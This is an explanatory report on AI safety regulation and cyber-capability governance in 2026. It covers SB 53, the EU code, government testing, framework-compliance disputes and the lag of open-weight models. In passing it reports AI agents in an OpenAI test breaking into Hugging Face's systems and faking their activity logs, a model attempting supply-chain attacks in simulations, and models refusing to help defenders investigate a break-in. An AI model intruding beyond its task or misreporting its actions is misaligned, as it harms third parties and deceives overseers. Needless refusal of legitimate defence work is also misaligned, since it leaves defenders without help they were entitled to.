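Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm. The cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. A company that would lose more than $1 million by delaying a release has little financial reason to fear a single penalty, though it may fear the publicity.

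### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties.

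The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It covers models that make large cyberattacks easier for people to carry out, which SB 53 seems to leave out.

Signatories also have less time to report than developers in California. They have five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack seems more likely to be reportable under these rules than under California's. It is less clear whether the rules cover a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, because the Act mainly covers models on the European market.

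The AI Office receives the framework and a safety report on each model. The public may get only summaries, without commercial secrets or details that would weaken the safeguards.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The Californian penalty would be larger if one failure counted as many violations, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

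### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told California lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. No one was killed or injured, and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion.

The state's reading is defensible, but the rule on deception leaves room for another. Mission Local reports that outside investigators found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's test was designed to measure whether models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exception for tests may not apply. But the deception would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and one attack with limited damage is weak evidence of that.

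A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. On 24 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was asking for a tougher version of SB 53, which it had opposed.

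California Attorney General Rob Bonta was able to act without an incident report. He opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about how closely it was watching them.

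California Attorney General Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and OpenAI responded that it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The title page of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not SB 53. Under those laws, the state doesn't have to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But if the case is decided under them, other developers will learn little about what SB 53 requires.

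### What government testers check

Government testers look at what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, which is different from checking whether a company followed its own rules. A tester that finds a model can break into a hardened network, for instance, still doesn't know whether the developer held back the release until the right people had approved it.

The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, both depend largely on developers' cooperation. AISI publishes many of its own findings, including unflattering ones such as GPT-6 Astra's attempts at supply-chain attacks in simulations, but it was Anthropic that disclosed CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards. A tester that publishes its own results is a stronger check, because the developer can't choose which results become public.

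President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a federal scheme for testing models' cyber abilities. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to create classified benchmarks and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer a model for review before its release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final order cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the order gives the administration its first direct role in testing models before release.

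Secret benchmarks are harder for a company to train for, but they prevent the public from comparing the government's level with OpenAI's "High" or "Critical", or seeing how close a model came to it.

Thirty days should be plenty for running existing tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra usually finished AISI's hardest range within a day. But AISI needed five months to build that range, so the government can't wait until a surprising model arrives to design the test.

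People also disagree about who should design the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a proposal for federal regulation because even cyber ability lacks agreed evaluation methods. It also objected that CAISI would have developed these methods with the companies it was measuring. Excluding developers would probably make the tests worse, because they know their models best, but they also have an interest in tests their models can pass.

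Federal oversight was still largely voluntary in the autumn. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump. It also mentioned reports that the Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

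Congress could make outside checks compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see whether staff followed the protocol.

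### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, in early February 2026. Its safeguards against misuse included automated monitoring and vetted access to advanced abilities, according to Fortune (2026). The complaint was about safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI's framework requires separately.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards its own framework requires. The group argued that the release also violated SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow that framework.

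OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods. Indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the system card. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure that kind of autonomy.

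The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the rule was already clear.

The watchdog has the better argument about the framework's wording. The 2025 LessWrong critique had already interpreted the framework as requiring these safeguards for a High cyber rating, before there was a particular release to criticize. OpenAI's position makes more sense as a judgement about danger, since a model that soon gets stuck without help is less likely to cause severe harm by itself. The framework lets a team argue that a model can't carry out harmful tasks on its own, but that argument is a way to meet the requirement, which still applies.

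Good faith might not fully protect OpenAI under SB 53. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so an honest misreading would probably bring a smaller penalty. If OpenAI's explanation actually changed the rule, the company also had to publish the modified framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

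The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or public finding is known. The dispute therefore hasn't settled whether a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model.

### The claim about Claude Mythos

Anthropic faced a similar accusation over Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on LessWrong, points to two rules in version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in its latest Risk Report:

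- The first applied when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the report.
- The second gave Anthropic 30 days after it determined that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic started using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. It published the discussion six weeks later, on 7 April, when it announced Project Glasswing. By then, several partner companies had been using the model for weeks.

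The post's author thinks this early access counted as public deployment, so Anthropic probably published too late. The author is much less sure that Anthropic broke the 30-day rule, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that a model qualifies, and the policy neither sets a deadline for that decision nor defines "significant". Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, which the author consulted, rated the case for a breach as stronger than the author did.

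One commenter defended Anthropic, arguing that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, and they couldn't use Mythos. Others pointed out that Anthropic had cited the rule on public releases in the system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion. The first commenter suggested that this passage might be left over from an earlier plan to release Mythos to everyone.

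The defence fits the ordinary meaning of "public" better. But on that reading, the first rule didn't apply when Anthropic gave a powerful model to a group of outside companies, which seems an odd gap. The facts are mostly agreed, so the dispute is about what Anthropic promised, and the policy is too vague to settle it.

No regulator is known to have taken up the claim. Even a clear breach might have had no legal consequences, because Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and treats this policy as voluntary. The author concedes that much of the argument is nitpicking, but worries that a company missing easy items on its own checklist will also miss hard ones.

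### How good are the promises?

A company can follow its framework perfectly and still do little if the framework sets weak requirements. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated what a company would score if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 companies. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

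| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Governance is probably the easiest part to improve, because companies can borrow arrangements from other industries without new science.

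Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company broke its commitments.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. The graders mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some scores required subjective judgement. SaferAI took its standard from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the study. The scores combine all the risks in each framework, so they don't show who handles cyber risk best. Anthropic and Google have both revised their frameworks since the scoring. According to the study, the low marks may partly reflect how new the field is.

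SB 53 may discourage companies from improving their safety commitments. It penalises a company for breaking its own framework but, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted, sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company that commits to an exact limit therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer commitment avoids.

### What outsiders can check today

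Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a framework, what reasons it gave for changes, and whether it released a system card with a new model. Researchers can also test a released model themselves, but they can see much less of what happens before release.

In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI what level it had assigned the models behind the Hugging Face attack under its Preparedness Framework, when it had done so, who had made the decision, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. A follow-up letter from his office lists these among the questions OpenAI had not answered. Without the answers, nobody outside the company can tell whether it followed its protocol in the most serious incident so far.

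OpenAI let outside investigators see far more than the public could, but Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. This meant they could describe what the agents did but couldn't judge whether the company had kept its promises.

California's officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) adds that even lawmakers may get redacted versions. The Attorney General can subpoena documents, but first needs a reason to investigate.

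In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So far, this has been roughly right. A watchdog group raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a forum post raised the one about Mythos, and Hugging Face found the intruder in its own systems.

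Whistleblowers could provide some of the missing oversight. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General or federal authorities, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who notices that someone has switched off a monitor may have to rely on older, more general laws for protection.

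*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that companies have much of the necessary expertise, so it makes sense to let them design their own precautions while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims. But it says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53.

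From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Under the state's current reading of the law, the office would not have to include the Hugging Face attack.

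## What can one company's protocol achieve if others release similar models?

One company's protocol can delay the spread of a dangerous cyber ability, but probably not for long. In 2026, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually took four to seven months to match the cyber abilities of the best closed models. The value of that delay depends on how much defenders repair in the meantime. A protocol also helps keep the company's own models from attacking anyone during development, regardless of what rivals do.

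### Why safeguards lose their hold

Most safeguards work because the developer runs the model on its own servers, where it can screen each request, ban an account, fix a weakness for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads the model's parameters, or weights, can run it on a private machine, where the developer can't see how they use it.

A released model keeps its refusal training, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily, according to AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Some leading open-weight models hardly refuse in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI.

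A developer can't recall copies of a model once it has published the weights, so it has to do its safety work beforehand. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can require new reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. Before such a release, its testers should also consider what outsiders could achieve by training the model further.

### How far behind open-weight models are

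To measure the lag, AISI looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which typically require more than ten years' experience. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It got about as far in the simulated attack as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

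The estimate is for the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, lagged by five months on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability. At advertised prices, though, a full-length run with DeepSeek's model cost $1.19, against about $85 for either Opus model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one Opus run.

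The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all predated the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI said its finding was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

Later in July, a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by CAISI (2026) and AISI had mixed results. Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest closed models at building exploits. It never achieved the most serious outcome in 41 tasks, while those models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. But it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 had begun to solve long operations that closed models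 first solved in early 2026, but that the strongest closed models were still much more reliable.

The next version of Kimi largely caught up with the spring jump. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected defenders in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so anyone could download a comparable model about five months after Mythos 5. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

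Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on one range, while Mythos 5 succeeded in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, this difference is too small to show which model is better.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of cyber tests and finds a lag of six to seven months. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months.

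| Test | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI and AISI, average steps on The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months until the weights came out |

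Closed models have since moved ahead again. AISI found that both Astra models beat Zero Energy, its hardest range, in every completed run, while neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished it. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so if the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. AISI's warning applies to this forecast too, because developers that matched one jump may take longer to match the next.

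### What the delay buys

One company's protocol can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. Defenders had about seven months between April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners, and November, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. By early November, maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, though some partners fixed a much larger share of the flaws in their own software. Attackers using Kimi won't necessarily find the flaws that remain.

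A simple estimate of the number of repairs is

repairs = days of delay × flaws fixed per day.

Maintainers were fixing about three of Anthropic's reported flaws per day. At that pace, they would fix about 360 during a four-month delay (120 days) and 630 during a seven-month delay (210 days). At a hypothetical six per day, they would fix 720 in four months. Doubling the repair rate would fix more flaws than extending the delay from four months to seven, and a company can pay for repairs without its rivals' agreement.

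The estimate also assumes that defenders have the model from the first day. If an open-weight rival will appear after five months anyway, and the company spends the first month testing its model privately, defenders have only four months left and would make a fifth fewer repairs. A pause like OpenAI's in August also leaves defenders less time, although it may still be justified to prevent accidents in training.

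One company's protocol could achieve more if open-weight developers train their models on the answers of closed ones, a practice called distillation. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits fits US allegations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Claude's safeguards block many answers about exploits, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn less about building them. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards make open-weight models take longer to match its cyber skills, and withholding the model entirely might delay them further. This is only a hypothesis, though, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that any such obstacle was temporary.

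Several companies share the credit for the delay. The lag is measured from the best closed models of any developer, and the leading closed developers trail each other by much less. AISI saw large jumps from both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview would have given defenders a few weeks at most. They got months because the other leading closed developers also used safeguards.

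### What the frameworks say about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a clause for the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
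- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the first real test of this clause in cybersecurity. It can complete attacks on simulated networks with some real defences, which is close to OpenAI's description of High. Anyone can use it without the developer's supervision. It seems to fall short of Critical, since it failed on Zero Energy. OpenAI would therefore have a much better argument for relaxing safeguards on a model about as strong as Kimi than for relaxing them on Astra.

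Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. This is part of the ordinary review, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much that baseline risk influenced the result.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, has one list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do, and a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explained that one company alone might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards. It cited a RAND report's judgement that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

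Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. In its Risk Reports, it must discuss any gap between what it does and what it recommends, so readers can see where it falls short. But the public goals in its new safety roadmap are not hard commitments.

OpenAI's clause keeps its stricter requirement until a rival releases a similar model, so the requirement may weaken just when dangerous models become common. Anthropic lists separately what it will do alone, and promises less there from the start. Its approach is more predictable because a competitor's release doesn't change that list.

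### Do such clauses invite a race?

Each company may use a less careful rival as a reason to become less careful itself. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over OpenAI's April 2025 update to its framework. OpenAI says it included the condition about staying more protective to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

That condition is weak against an open-weight rival. If the rival model has practically no working safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticises OpenAI even for practices that other companies share, because "Reality does not grade on a curve." He wasn't writing specifically about this clause, but his point applies to it.

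The condition about overall risk is stricter, but small increases can add up. Suppose an open-weight release has raised the yearly chance of a severe attack to 4%, and looser safeguards at one company would add 0.2 percentage points. The company could plausibly call this too small to be meaningful. If five companies reason the same way, the chance rises by a quarter, to 5%.

Strict safeguards at one company may do little once attackers have an alternative. OpenAI says a rival's release could limit how much its own safeguards reduce risk. If a criminal can download an equally good model, blocking their request on ChatGPT mainly inconveniences them, while defenders are still hindered when their legitimate requests are blocked by mistake.

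This argument is convincing for abilities that are already freely available, but not for those that open-weight alternatives lack. The criminal and the state-backed group in the 2025 campaigns used Claude even though its owner could watch and ban them, presumably because they thought it was worth the risk. Restraint by the leading company therefore matters most while its model is ahead, and the company should be able to relax some older safeguards while keeping those on its newest abilities. The argument is also no reason to weaken containment during training, since a rival's model doesn't make a company's own agents any less likely to break into someone's servers.

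Some companies argue that open weights help defenders. In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, asked US policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Hugging Face, which also signed, had run into this problem that month, when commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in. Defenders can run an open-weight model without anyone's approval. However, the argument supports giving defenders access more strongly than it supports releasing the latest abilities openly, because vetted defenders can get those abilities from closed developers.

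A careful company can also influence its rivals. Anthropic hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top", and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It had less success using its thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act together.

### What developers have promised jointly

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for companies to set up four levels of checks, including outside evaluations and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves the companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

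In the Paris Call of 9 November, published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to share warnings about serious cyber incidents, but only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify and report such incidents.

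Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models. They say it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of openness, but they don't say how they will do it.

Two published lists of the signatories to the Paris call for AI safety and security differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, and says the declaration is still open to others. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits the company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists.

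*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. The declaration also sets no shared limit on risk, so signatories could all comply while disagreeing about which models are too dangerous to release.

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose models determined the lag in the tests above, signed neither document. For the lag, their absence matters more than any other company's. Their participation would matter most for a rule that delayed the release of the weights of models above an agreed level of cyber ability, but the Paris Call contains no such rule.
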